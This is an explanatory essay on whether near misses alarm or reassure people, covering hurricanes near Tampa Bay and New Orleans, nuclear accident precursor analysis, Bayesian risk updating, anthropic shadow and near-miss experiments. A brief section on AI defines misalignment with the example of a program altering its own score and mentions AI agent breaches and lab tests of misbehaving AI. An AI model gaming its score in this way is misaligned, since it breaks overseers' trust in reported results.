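# Near misses and perceived risk: do averted disasters alarm people or reassure them?

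## What is a near miss?

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, at least partly because of luck. The usual example is a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment, but engineers, psychologists and management researchers also apply the term to incidents involving reactors, aircraft and oil wells. They study near misses because people could learn many of the same lessons from them as from disasters, with far less harm, though people do not always learn those lessons.

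Hurricane Ian was a near miss for Tampa Bay, Florida. In late September 2022, emergency officials there ordered hundreds of thousands of people to leave and warned of a 15-foot flood. Then the storm shifted and came ashore near Fort Myers, about 100 miles to the south, and officials tied more than 140 deaths to it. The Tampa Bay Times article *The worst of Hurricane Ian missed Tampa Bay. What if it hadn't?* reports that within days people in the spared region were back in the bars and on the beach with "another close call" behind them. The newspaper's reporters treated the miss as a warning. They compared flood maps of the two areas and counted 258,000 homes and apartment buildings around Tampa Bay that storms of Ian's strength could flood, compared with 199,000 around Fort Myers (no single storm would reach them all).

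Tampa Bay's history can support either reassurance or alarm. The area has come through many hurricane seasons, but a slightly different storm track would have flooded it. The question is which lesson people tend to take from an averted disaster, and why. The answer matters on the Florida coast, where residents who feel safe may ignore the next evacuation order. The question has also come up in debates about artificial intelligence, where some people expect small failures to frighten the world into guarding against large ones.

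### Luck and closeness

Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon of Georgetown University and their co-authors have studied near misses in a series of experiments. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes them as events that have "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster but, by chance, do not". This excludes a storm that was never likely to reach land. It also excludes an escape that people owe entirely to competence, such as when a trained crew puts out a kitchen fire in the ordinary way.

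Engineers tend instead to define a near miss by how close it came to being an accident. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, describe an accident as a sequence in which something abnormal happens, more dangerous states follow, and an uncontrolled release of energy finally kills people or wrecks property. Any such sequence that stops before the release is an accident precursor, and a near miss is a precursor that stops just before it.

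The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its main power supply and everything depends on the last emergency generator, which starts. By the engineers' measure, that is a near miss whatever the generator's condition. By Tinsley's, it is a near miss if the plant was lucky, for example because the generator had failed its last two tests. It is not one if the generator was sound and its operators had good reason to expect it to start, since the design then worked. Gnoni and Saleh concede that there is no generally agreed definition and that the line between a near miss and a mere "incident" is partly subjective. The choice of definition matters here because much of the argument over particular escapes is about how much of the outcome was due to luck.

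A near miss is also always a miss of a particular harm, for particular people. Hurricane Ian missed Tampa Bay and hit Fort Myers. Hurricane Milton, in October 2024, was a near miss for Tampa Bay as a flood from the sea but a disaster as a windstorm and a rainstorm. Forecasters had warned of a surge, the wall of seawater that a hurricane drives ashore, of more than 10 feet, and the mayor of Tampa had told people in the evacuation zones that they would die if they stayed. Milton's centre crossed the coast about 70 miles south of the city, as ABC News explained in *Why Milton's 'reverse surge' sucked water away from flood-fearing Tampa*. North of the centre, the wind blew off the land and pushed water out of the bay. NY1 (2025) gives the surge as 1 to 2 feet in Tampa Bay and 4 to 6 feet near the landfall. Yet in St. Petersburg the wind tore the roof off a baseball stadium and threw a construction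 crane into an office building, and more than 9 inches of rain fell in three hours.

### False alarms, contained accidents and demonstrations

People use "near miss", "false alarm" and "close call" loosely, and three other kinds of event are easy to confuse with a near miss.

| Kind of event | What happened | Cases in later sections |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A real hazard came close, and luck helped to turn it aside | Hurricanes that missed; nuclear close calls that became public decades later |
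| False alarm | The hazard was never there | Y2K, on the sceptics' account |
| Contained accident | Harm began, and people or safeguards stopped it | Three Mile Island; chatbots that failed and whose makers quickly withdrew or fixed them; the AI agent breaches of 2026 |
| Staged demonstration | Researchers arranged the failure, and no one was ever exposed to it | Laboratory tests in which AI systems misbehave |

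A contained incident is a real AI failure, outside the laboratory, that someone or something stopped before it did serious harm. A laboratory demonstration is a staged test in which researchers show that an AI system can misbehave. A contained incident is like a car that skids and stops short of a wall, while a demonstration is like a crash test. A demonstration can show that a failure is possible, but it involves no lucky escape because no real victim was in danger.

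Several cases fit two rows. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, part of a reactor core melted in 1979 and some radioactive gas and iodine escaped. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a survey of events that changed the politics of a technology, lists the harm as too small to measure. For the reactor, this was an expensive accident. For the people living nearby, it was a near miss if luck helped contain the radiation, and otherwise a success for the safety systems.

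A false alarm can also be a near miss. If a military computer reports incoming missiles that nobody launched, the danger is real because a frightened commander could start a war by firing back.

Y2K is harder to classify. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that these machines would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. Organisations repaired their systems, the date passed quietly, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had been small all along. Strictly, it was not a near miss on either account, because luck did not avert a disaster. It belongs here because of what psychologists and emergency planners call the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real. Someone who sees only the quiet outcome cannot easily tell whether the repairs were what prevented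 a disaster.

Hurricane warnings raise a related worry, the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing warnings after earlier ones were not followed by harm. Officials fear it whenever they evacuate a coast and the storm goes elsewhere. The cry-wolf effect concerns trust in the people who give the warning, so a resident could lose faith in forecasters and still be afraid of hurricanes. The experiments are about the near-miss effect, in which people who know of an earlier harmless escape judge the hazard itself less dangerous and take fewer precautions.

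### Perceived risk and the two readings

Calculated risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In September 2004, forecasters gave Hurricane Ivan a one-in-four chance of staying on course for New Orleans and arriving as an extreme storm. *What if Hurricane Ivan Had Not Missed New Orleans?*, a column published two months later in the disaster research newsletter *Natural Hazards Observer*, estimated that a direct strike would have killed 40,000 to 60,000 people. Multiplying that toll by the one-in-four chance gives an expected toll, while the storm was still at sea, of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. The estimate of lives lost is rough, but even a tenth of it would make a strong case for evacuating.

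Perceived risk is how dangerous something feels to a person, and it can differ from the calculated risk. About 600,000 people left metropolitan New Orleans before Hurricane Ivan, and about as many stayed. According to evacuation surveys cited in the column, two thirds of those who had the means to leave but didn't stayed because they felt safe in their homes. Ivan veered off and came ashore in Alabama. Nine months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the column described what Ivan would have done if it had not veered off, including putting parts of the city under as much as 20 feet of water.

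In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) distinguished felt risk from statistical risk because they suspected that a near miss mainly changes felt risk. On their account, a person can feel safer after a near miss while still believing that the odds of a disaster are unchanged. Whether that person is mistaken is a separate question, and not a trivial one, because a harmless outcome is some evidence about the risk.

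How a near miss affects perceived risk depends on how people interpret it. In a resilient interpretation, people see a disaster that did not happen and conclude that the system copes. In a vulnerable interpretation, they see a disaster that almost happened and conclude that the system is weak. "Resilient" describes the interpretation, not the system, so people can interpret a near miss as resilient even when the levee involved is about to collapse.

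Dillon says in *Close encounters* that every near miss can be read as reassuring or alarming, and people sometimes read one both ways at once. The morning after Hurricane Milton, a retired business owner in St. Petersburg told reporters, "People here are resilient," and then, "We dodged the bomb" (Stars and Stripes, 2024). He acknowledged the danger in the second remark, but he predicted that the storm would not change anyone's mind about the safety of living by the bay.

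Whether a near miss alarms or reassures someone depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures how prone someone is to either reaction. Its developers tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and kept ten. Scores on those ten helped predict how people responded to a disaster scenario. So people in a town that escaped a disaster may hold settled and opposite opinions about the escape, even if they all had the same information.

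Two more ideas help to explain why the readings diverge. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. It favours the resilient reading, because ignoring an evacuation order looks sensible if the flood never comes. Signal value has the opposite effect. It is the degree to which an event suggests to the public that worse may follow, regardless of the harm the event itself did. A bad motorway crash has little signal value because people already know that cars are dangerous, while a minor accident in a technology they do not understand can have a great deal.

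### Misalignment and warning shots

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. A simple example would be a program that is supposed to solve a set of problems but instead finds a way to alter its own score. The worry is that a much more capable system might do something similar where the stakes are high and people cannot easily stop it.

In debates on AI, "warning shot" loosely means a failure short of catastrophe that might move people to act. AI Impacts quotes a stricter definition, under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something even worse by making people more concerned. It also lists the broader term "warning sign", meaning any event that increases concern, and notes that people sometimes use "warning shot" as a synonym for it. Both of these older definitions include increased concern,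 so an AI failure that left everyone calmer could not count as a warning shot, and the claim that warning shots raise concern would be true by definition. The looser sense requires only that a failure might move people to act, so whether warning shots raise concern can be tested against evidence.

### Three audiences

People who lived through a near miss may react differently from outsiders, partly because they know how hard the precautions were. Some drivers fleeing Hurricane Ivan took 11 hours to make a trip that normally takes less than an hour and a half, and many who went as far as Texas were on the road for more than 20. They then learned that the storm had gone elsewhere. Other residents gave bad experiences of earlier evacuations as one reason for staying put. Someone who has been through this may be no less afraid of hurricanes but much less willing to evacuate again.

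People who only hear about a near miss don't experience the traffic jam or the relief. They know only what they are told, so they are natural subjects for experiments that vary the story. Some people are in both positions. Residents of Tampa Bay lived through Hurricane Ian's near miss and then saw the pictures from Fort Myers Beach. Cody Fritz, who led the storm surge unit at the National Hurricane Center, hoped the pictures would show them what the water could do without their having to suffer it. Nearly everyone learns of AI failures secondhand, and often the first account comes from the company whose system failed.

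That company belongs to the third audience, the organisation responsible, which sees far more near misses than the public does. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, contrast harrowing escapes, which leave people shaken and looking for lessons, with the small failures in everyday business that do no immediate harm and go unremarked. An organisation also has its own reasons to prefer one reading of a near miss. Gnoni and Saleh point out that employees who must sign near-miss reports have a strong reason to keep quiet, because they fear liability. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, describe a conflict, when an event is rare, between an organisation's need to agree on an account of what happened and its need to get that account right.

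These audiences talk to one another, but little research has examined this. Dillon notes that people's precautions depend partly on what their neighbours do. She asks, but does not answer, which interpretation would prevail in a group if a near miss reassured some members and alarmed others.

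## Should an escape raise or lower a reasoned estimate of risk?

Someone who feels safer after an escape may be making a mistake or may have learned something. To tell which, it helps to work out how far a careful reasoner would revise the risk on the same evidence. A simple model is enough for this. A disaster happens when a hazard arises and the defences against it fail, so

disaster rate = (how often the hazard arises) × (chance that the defences fail).

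If a dangerous storm reaches a town once in ten years, and the levee fails in one such storm in five, the town should expect a flood about once in fifty years. The levee is a defence, which here means anything that can keep a hazard from causing harm, including backup pumps, alert staff and luck.

A near miss shows that the hazard does arise, which is a reason to raise the estimated chance of it arising, and that the defences held this time, which is a reason to lower the estimated chance of them failing. The estimated risk of disaster can therefore rise or fall.

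### A worked example

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which is an initial estimate and a measure of how firmly to hold it, and revises the prior with new evidence. For the rate of a hazard, statisticians often use a Gamma prior, which works like a record of past events. Gamma(1, 50 years) represents having seen one hazard in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. Gamma(50, 500 years) gives 0.1 a year and is much firmer, because it rests on 50 hazards instead of one.

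The usual prior for the chance that the defences fail is a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of failures and successes. Beta(1, 1) stands for one of each, so it gives a chance of one half. It treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, which suits defences that nobody has tested. Beta(1, 9) stands for one failure in ten trials.

Suppose the hazard arises once in the next ten years and the defences stop it. The reasoner adds one hazard and ten years to the Gamma record and one success to the Beta tally. In the case where little was known about either part, the estimated hazard rate rises from 1/50 to 2/60 a year, and the estimated chance that the defences fail falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The product of the two rises from 0.0100 to 0.0111 disasters a year.

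| Starting knowledge | Hazards per year | Chance that defences fail | Disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard poorly known, defences untested: Gamma(1, 50 years), Beta(1, 1) | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.0100 → 0.0111 |
| Hazard poorly known, defences trusted: Gamma(1, 50 years), Beta(1, 9) | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.0020 → 0.0030 |
| Hazard well known, defences untested: Gamma(50, 500 years), Beta(1, 1) | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.050 → 0.033 |
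| Both well known: Gamma(50, 500 years), Beta(50, 50) | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.50 → 0.495 | 0.050 → 0.0495 |

Whether an escape should raise or lower the estimate of risk depends on what was uncertain beforehand. The same event raises the estimate by half if people trusted the defences but knew little about the hazard, and cuts it by a third if they knew the hazard well but had never seen the defences tested. An escape from a hazard that few people had thought possible should usually alarm them, while an untested levee that holds against a familiar kind of storm should reassure the people behind it.

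Where both parts were uncertain, whether a near miss raises or lowers the estimate can depend on the length of the period observed. If the single hazard had come in twenty years instead of ten, the estimate would have fallen slightly, to 0.0095. Ten years with no hazard would have lowered it to 0.0083, and a hazard that got through would have raised it to 0.0222. In this case, a near miss in ten years implies more risk than a decade without hazards, but much less than a disaster.

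The model helps explain a disagreement that safety managers often run into, in which both sides may be reasoning well from different knowledge. Sandman notes in *Warning, or False Alarm?* that safety professionals treat a near miss as a warning because they already know roughly how many near misses there are for every accident. In the model's terms, they know the chance that the defences fail, so another near miss can only raise their estimate of how often the hazard arises. A worker who does not know that ratio may reasonably take the escape as a sign that the behaviour is fairly safe.

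Hurricane Ian's swerve away from Tampa Bay comes closest to the bottom row of the table. Forecasters have long records of Florida storms and how their tracks vary, so one more miss should have barely changed the estimate. The pictures from Fort Myers could still have corrected anyone who had underestimated the damage from a surge, but the model doesn't include the size of the harm.

### When only the last defence holds

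So far the model has treated the defences as one block that either holds or fails. Many systems have several defences, and then it matters how many of them the hazard got through. Suppose a plant has three separate defences, each with a Beta(1, 9) prior, so that each has an estimated one-in-ten chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Then a hazard breaks through two of them and the third stops it. The estimates for the two that failed rise from 0.10 to 0.18, and the estimate for the third falls to 0.09. The estimated chance that all three fail therefore triples to about 3 in 1,000, even though the plant escaped. If the first defence had stopped the hazard, that chance would have fallen slightly, to 0.9 in 1,000.

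Tripling the estimate may not be enough. The calculation assumes that each defence fails independently of the others, but two failures on one day suggest a shared cause, such as poor maintenance. A shared cause would also cast doubt on the defence that held.

### Accident precursor analysis

Nuclear engineers made this kind of reasoning routine. Core meltdowns are so rare that counting them gives little information about how likely the next one is, but plants report less serious problems every month. Acting on a 1978 recommendation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants.

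Plants must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff review the reports for possible precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two kinds. In the first, something sets off an accident sequence, such as a sudden loss of outside power. The staff use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability that the reactor core would be damaged, given that event and any equipment that failed with it. In the second, a piece of safety equipment was out of order but nothing happened that required it. The staff calculate how much the probability of core damage increased while the equipment was out of order.

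An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. The staff guard against outcome bias by asking how often the remaining defences would hold, so the core's survival does not lower the score.

In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives the event a score of four in a million. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator mistakenly closed a valve in one cooling system while its twin was out for maintenance, leaving the plant without either for four minutes. The NRC rated the event's safety significance very low and did not count it as a precursor, because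 the gap was short and neither system was needed during it.

The staff reviewed 165 reports from 2024, analysed 24 closely and found nine precursors, plus a tenth that had come to light without a report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. A regulator who only counted near misses would have given those two the same weight as each of the others.

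Analysts can also use precursors to estimate how often real accidents will happen. The simplest method adds up the probabilities, so ten events that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage count as a hundredth of an accident. Statisticians have proposed more refined methods, and Bier and Yi (1995) compared some of them on simulated data in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. They note that near misses can help produce accurate estimates when accidents are scarce.

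Every score depends on the model of the plant behind it. *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that investigators of a major accident sometimes find earlier events that had signalled it. Some of those events pointed to a cause nobody had recognised, and others to a known cause that analysts had rated too unlikely. If a near miss reveals a route to disaster that the model left out, the analysts need to add it, and the estimate will usually rise.

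### When people know the odds

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that someone who relaxes after an escape is wrong, because few people could say what their priors were. Researchers avoid this problem by telling participants the odds. Suppose everyone in an experiment learns that a storm has a one-in-four chance of hitting their town, and half of them also learn that earlier storms did no harm. The earlier storms add no information about the chance of a hit, because the odds are already given. In the model's terms, the stated odds are like a prior based on an endless record, which one more observation cannot move. The two groups should therefore take the same precautions, and it would be a bias if those who heard about the escapes took either fewer or more.

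This holds only if the stated odds cover both the chance that the storm will hit and the chance that it will damage the house if it does. Someone who knows only the first could reasonably learn something from a storm that hit and did no damage. Participants may also doubt the experimenter's figure.

Even when nobody knows the odds, the model limits how much an escape should change people's estimates of risk. In the table's most reassuring case, one escape justifies cutting the estimate by a third. A household that stops preparing altogether after one lucky season has reacted much more strongly than that justifies.

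### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Escapes are also harder to interpret when the disaster would have killed everyone who could record it. Tampa Bay's escapes are easy to put in proportion because people in Fort Myers can describe the storms that hit them. Nobody could describe an event that killed all of humanity, so any record of the past that people can read must be a record of survival.

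Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record is misleading about disasters that could have killed everyone, because only survivors can consult it. Their example is a vast volcanic eruption with an even chance of happening in a given period and a one-in-ten chance of leaving any human survivors. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50 would have an eruption in their past. Their inhabitants would see a frequency of one in eleven, when the true chance is one in two, 5.5 times higher. The gap widens as the event gets deadlier. For an event certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors place no confidence in estimates based on history.

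On this view, a record of escapes is weak evidence of safety. The paper deals mainly with natural hazards such as eruptions and asteroid strikes, and it notes that the distant past usually reveals little about man-made ones. People have still applied the argument to the Cold War. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an essay opposing the argument, describes this version as the claim that survival without a nuclear war proves nothing, because only people in worlds that survived are around to ask. This reasoning requires a war that would kill everyone, and many nuclear wars would leave survivors.

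The main objection is that survival is itself evidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines Jack, who lives on a planet with deadly eruptions, and Jill, who studies that planet's history safely from Mars. Jill can treat the eruptions like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and use their frequency to estimate the chance of another. Jack knows the same facts, and Thomas argues that he learns nothing more about the eruption rate from the fact that his life depended on the outcome.

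The 5.5-fold correction is mistaken because it ignores how unlikely survival would have been on a dangerous planet. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and compare a true chance of one in two with a true chance of one in eleven. Among planets that survived, one eruption in eleven periods is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, which is the effect Ćirković and his co-authors describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Together, these favour the lower chance by about 70 to 1, exactly as if the periods were coin tosses. Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the point with Russian roulette, where a player who is still alive has reason to think that the gun was one of the safer ones.

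Thomas acknowledges that his answer rests on an assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, on which philosophers who study self-locating evidence disagree. His argument seems the stronger one to me, at least for a hazard whose chance stays constant. But even if he is right, a short record gives little reassurance. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be about 92 percent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower risk by only about two to one.

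## What happens in experiments when people learn of an earlier escape?

In most near-miss experiments, everyone reads about a danger, some participants also learn that people escaped it earlier by luck, and the researchers compare what the groups do next. Dillon and Tinsley ran the best-known of these experiments, some with Matthew Cronin, on space missions and hurricanes. They reported that people who knew of an escape took more risks.

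### Rating a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 paper first tested how people judge someone else's decisions. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a mission's success, its failure or a near miss, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

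Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 by describing medical decisions and gambles to students, along with how each had turned out. The students knew everything the decision maker had known, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. Those the researchers asked said the outcome should not count.

If the manager in the experiment made the same decisions in every version of the story, a fair judge would give all three versions the same rating. Participants were therefore right to rate the lucky manager and the successful one alike. Their mistake was to rate the lucky manager differently from the one who failed, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they were too kind to the lucky manager or too harsh on the one who failed. Dillon and Tinsley emphasise the kindness, arguing that when nobody holds a manager to account for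 a narrow escape, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn.

The ratings also don't show whether participants thought the mission was safe. To find out, Dillon and Tinsley had to let people take the risk themselves.

### Taking the risk

In the paper's other experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. The online supplement shows screens from a game in which players entered a mission's operations each day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, all players read data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Players who had near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option, which Dillon and Tinsley attribute to lower perceived risk.

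They also considered whether the players were learning from experience as a careful reasoner would. Their analysis suggests not, because players felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that feelings of danger come from association, so a hazard that has passed harmlessly brings harmless memories to mind, while probability estimates come from following rules. A climber who has crossed a loose slope ten times might estimate the chance of a rockfall correctly and still feel safe there.

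This account is plausible, but part of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Participants who have just read a probability on a screen can repeat it when asked, whether or not they believe it, so an unchanged estimate may show only that they remember the figure.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied household decisions rather than space missions. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarizes the first experiment in *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). About 100 people imagined that they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against floods. One group had no information about past near misses, another learned of one the year before, and the third learned of near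 misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. A press release on Newswise adds that they chose less cover and that some chose none.

The experiment was small, with about 33 people in each of its three groups if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that size would detect a difference between 80 and 50 percent about three times in four, but would usually miss one between 70 and 50 percent. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overstate it, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance.

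Buying less insurance might also have been reasonable, depending on what the participants thought they knew. Someone with no idea how well a house withstands storms might start by estimating a one-half chance of damage in each one, as in the Beta(1, 1) prior used earlier. After three storms without damage, that person could correctly lower the estimate to one fifth. This would apply only if the storms had reached the house, since a hurricane that turns away at sea gives no evidence of how well the house withstands storms.

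The paper's evacuation experiment does more to rule out this defence. Participants decided whether to leave home before a hurricane. Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability that the hurricane would cause damage and still found that near-miss information had a strong effect. Because the probability covered damage and not just the storm's arrival, an earlier escape should have made little difference. Participants could still have taken the probability as an average for the area and thought that a house with a good record was safer than most. Dillon's explanation, in the press release, is that people may admit that chance saved them and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

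According to the press release, both "professional risk experts" and the general public showed the effect. The paper's abstract describes these experts only as individuals with specific interests in risk and natural disasters, and ASIS calls them "risk-interested participants", so they may not have been trained to judge hurricanes. The NASA staff in the 2008 paper were professionals, and they judged the lucky manager as generously as the students did. But they were judging a manager in a story, not deciding whether a real spacecraft was ready to launch.

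### Optimism and neglected statistics

People who take more risk after an escape may have become more willing to gamble, or they may expect things to go better. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tried to separate these explanations. In the first of two experiments, participants facing a hurricane threat received no information about earlier storms, learned of a near miss that had done no harm, or learned of one with some conspicuous bad news attached. Those who knew of the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups.

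Participants' appetite for risk was the same in all three groups, but their general optimism differed. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the story changed people's optimism, which then changed what they did. This fits the idea that a near miss makes the danger seem smaller, which can lead people to take fewer precautions even when their appetite for risk hasn't changed.

The evidence for that chain is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned the stories, so the story must have caused any systematic difference between the groups, but they did not randomly assign optimism. Someone who has decided to ride out a storm may become more hopeful to feel better about the decision, and a mediation analysis would find much the same pattern as if the hope had come first.

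In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Samuel Kirshner (2021) proposed a different mechanism, base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how often something happens across all cases and too much to the case in front of them. According to construal level theory, people can think about the same event concretely, in terms of its details, or abstractly, in terms of its general features. Kirshner reasoned that thinking concretely would lead people to give a particular escape more weight than the statistics.

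He tested this in four studies. In one, people who tended to think more abstractly gave the manager responsible for a near miss worse ratings. That was only a correlation, so in another study he prompted some participants to think abstractly and others concretely, and the concrete group rated the manager more highly. He then studied personal decisions about natural disasters, where he reports evidence of base-rate neglect, and how the time since a near miss affects decisions. The prompting technique is a reason for some caution, since many similar results in psychology have failed to replicate.

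On Kirshner's account, people neglect base rates, so they should give a lower probability of disaster after hearing of an escape. On Dillon and Tinsley's felt-risk account, they could give the same probability as before but worry less. An experimenter could test this by asking people to bet on the probability, so that repeating a figure they did not believe would cost them money.

### A river that usually floods

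These experiments asked people to imagine hazards they might never have faced. Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023), in *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, studied people who lived with a real flood risk. The Seveso river often bursts out of its underground channel beneath northern Milan, and the city had 104 floods between 1976 and 2016. In autumn 2018 a violent storm flooded other parts of northern Italy, but the Seveso did not overflow.

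Bogani, of the University of Trento, and his co-authors in Milan recruited people through neighbourhood Facebook groups. They analysed answers from 241 people, 151 from areas where the River Seveso floods and 90 mainly from districts its floods don't reach. All read about the river and its history of flooding. A randomly chosen group also read that it had stayed within its banks during the recent storm, and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed. The control group saw a map instead. Everyone then rated statements from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement). The table gives the average scores.

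| Measure | Flood-prone areas: read of the escape | Flood-prone areas: control | Safe areas: read of the escape | Safe areas: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of floods | 3.77 | 4.44 | 4.16 | 4.52 |
| Expected damage | 3.65 | 4.06 | 3.67 | 3.73 |
| Intention to take precautions | 3.04 | 2.99 | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| Intention to buy insurance | 2.08 | 2.40 | 1.78 | 2.24 |

Across both areas, perceived risk averaged 3.92 among people who had read about the escape and 4.47 in the control group. If the text had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap is moderate, a little over a third of the typical spread in people's scores. Bogani and colleagues found no sign that the gap was smaller among people from the flood-prone districts, although their sample could have missed a modest difference.

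This is the best independent evidence that an escape lowers perceived risk, but it has weaknesses. Both groups lived in or near Milan and answered after the storm, so many people in the control group probably knew that the river had not flooded. In that case the text mostly reminded people of the escape, and the photograph may have caused some of the effect. Some of the reassurance may also have been justified. One of the two statements about risk was that the river would probably overflow the next time heavy rain fell. A violent storm without a flood is evidence against that, though only weak evidence for a river with more than a hundred floods on record.

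The results for precautions are much less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people who read of the escape were less inclined to protect themselves, but the direct comparisons do not establish this. The two groups had almost the same average on the nine statements about precautions. Those who had read of the escape scored about 0.4 points lower on intention to buy insurance, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of this size would detect a difference like that less than half the time, so the result is inconclusive.

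The claim about precautions rests on a mediation analysis. People who read about the escape perceived less risk, people who perceived less risk expected less damage, and people who expected less damage were less inclined to take precautions. Each link was statistically significant, as was the whole chain. But this indirect effect matters little in practice if the precautions people intend to take barely change overall.

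Bogani and colleagues also simulated a neighbourhood of 1,615 households that could insure themselves against floods. In the near-miss version, an average of 475 households bought insurance, compared with 531 in the control version, and expected losses were about 5.5 percent higher. The simulation adds little to the survey because both versions drew households' intentions from the survey answers. The near-miss version used answers from flood-prone districts and the control version used answers from safe ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the escape with the effect of where people live. Running each version 100 times made the difference look very certain but did not make the survey answers more precise.

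### Experiments with money at stake

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, tested insurance choices with real money, unlike experiments in which participants decide whether to insure against an imaginary flood. They told 160 people at a laboratory in Essen, Germany, that an on-screen roulette wheel with 18 fields would spin once in each of 18 rounds. If it stopped on the one black field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of the experiment's currency, worth about 14 euros if the computer later picked that round for payment. A fair price for the insurance was therefore one unit. A near miss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the black one. Participants could see the wheel, so a near miss gave them no information about the next spin.

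In one version, participants buying insurance stated the most they would pay for it, and the computer then drew a price at random. They bought the insurance at that price if it was no higher than their maximum. Because their answer affected whether they bought but not how much they paid, they had no reason to understate what the insurance was worth to them. Their valuations did not change significantly after a near miss, but the sample of 16 buyers and 16 sellers could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

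In another version, participants traded insurance with one another, and after a near miss the buyers raised their bids by about a quarter of a unit, compared with an average bid of 2.2 units across the experiment. Higher bids for insurance mean more caution, which is the opposite of the near-miss effect. Heinrich and colleagues think that traders were partly responding to what they expected other people to do. A trader who believes that earlier spins of the wheel don't affect later ones may still bid more if others seem likely to be alarmed.

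Heinrich and his co-authors suggest that their results differ from Dillon and Tinsley's partly because the earlier work used hypothetical stories. This may be true of the insurance and evacuation studies, but it is less clear for the 2008 game, because Dillon and Tinsley's supplement includes a screen that described payoffs to students. The studies also differ in that a wheel stopping one field short of a loss is a very vivid near miss. Heinrich and his co-authors cite a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just after it. If such a small detail can reverse the reaction, it is hard to generalise from a roulette wheel to hurricanes.

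*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments with 841 students, who earned a bonus that depended on their score. In each round, students chose a house on a map with three villages. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit about 90 of the 100 houses. In the third, disasters came ten times as often but hit only about nine houses at a time. Any single house therefore faced the same risk in both dangerous villages, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. A near miss was a disaster that damaged other houses in the village but spared the student's own.

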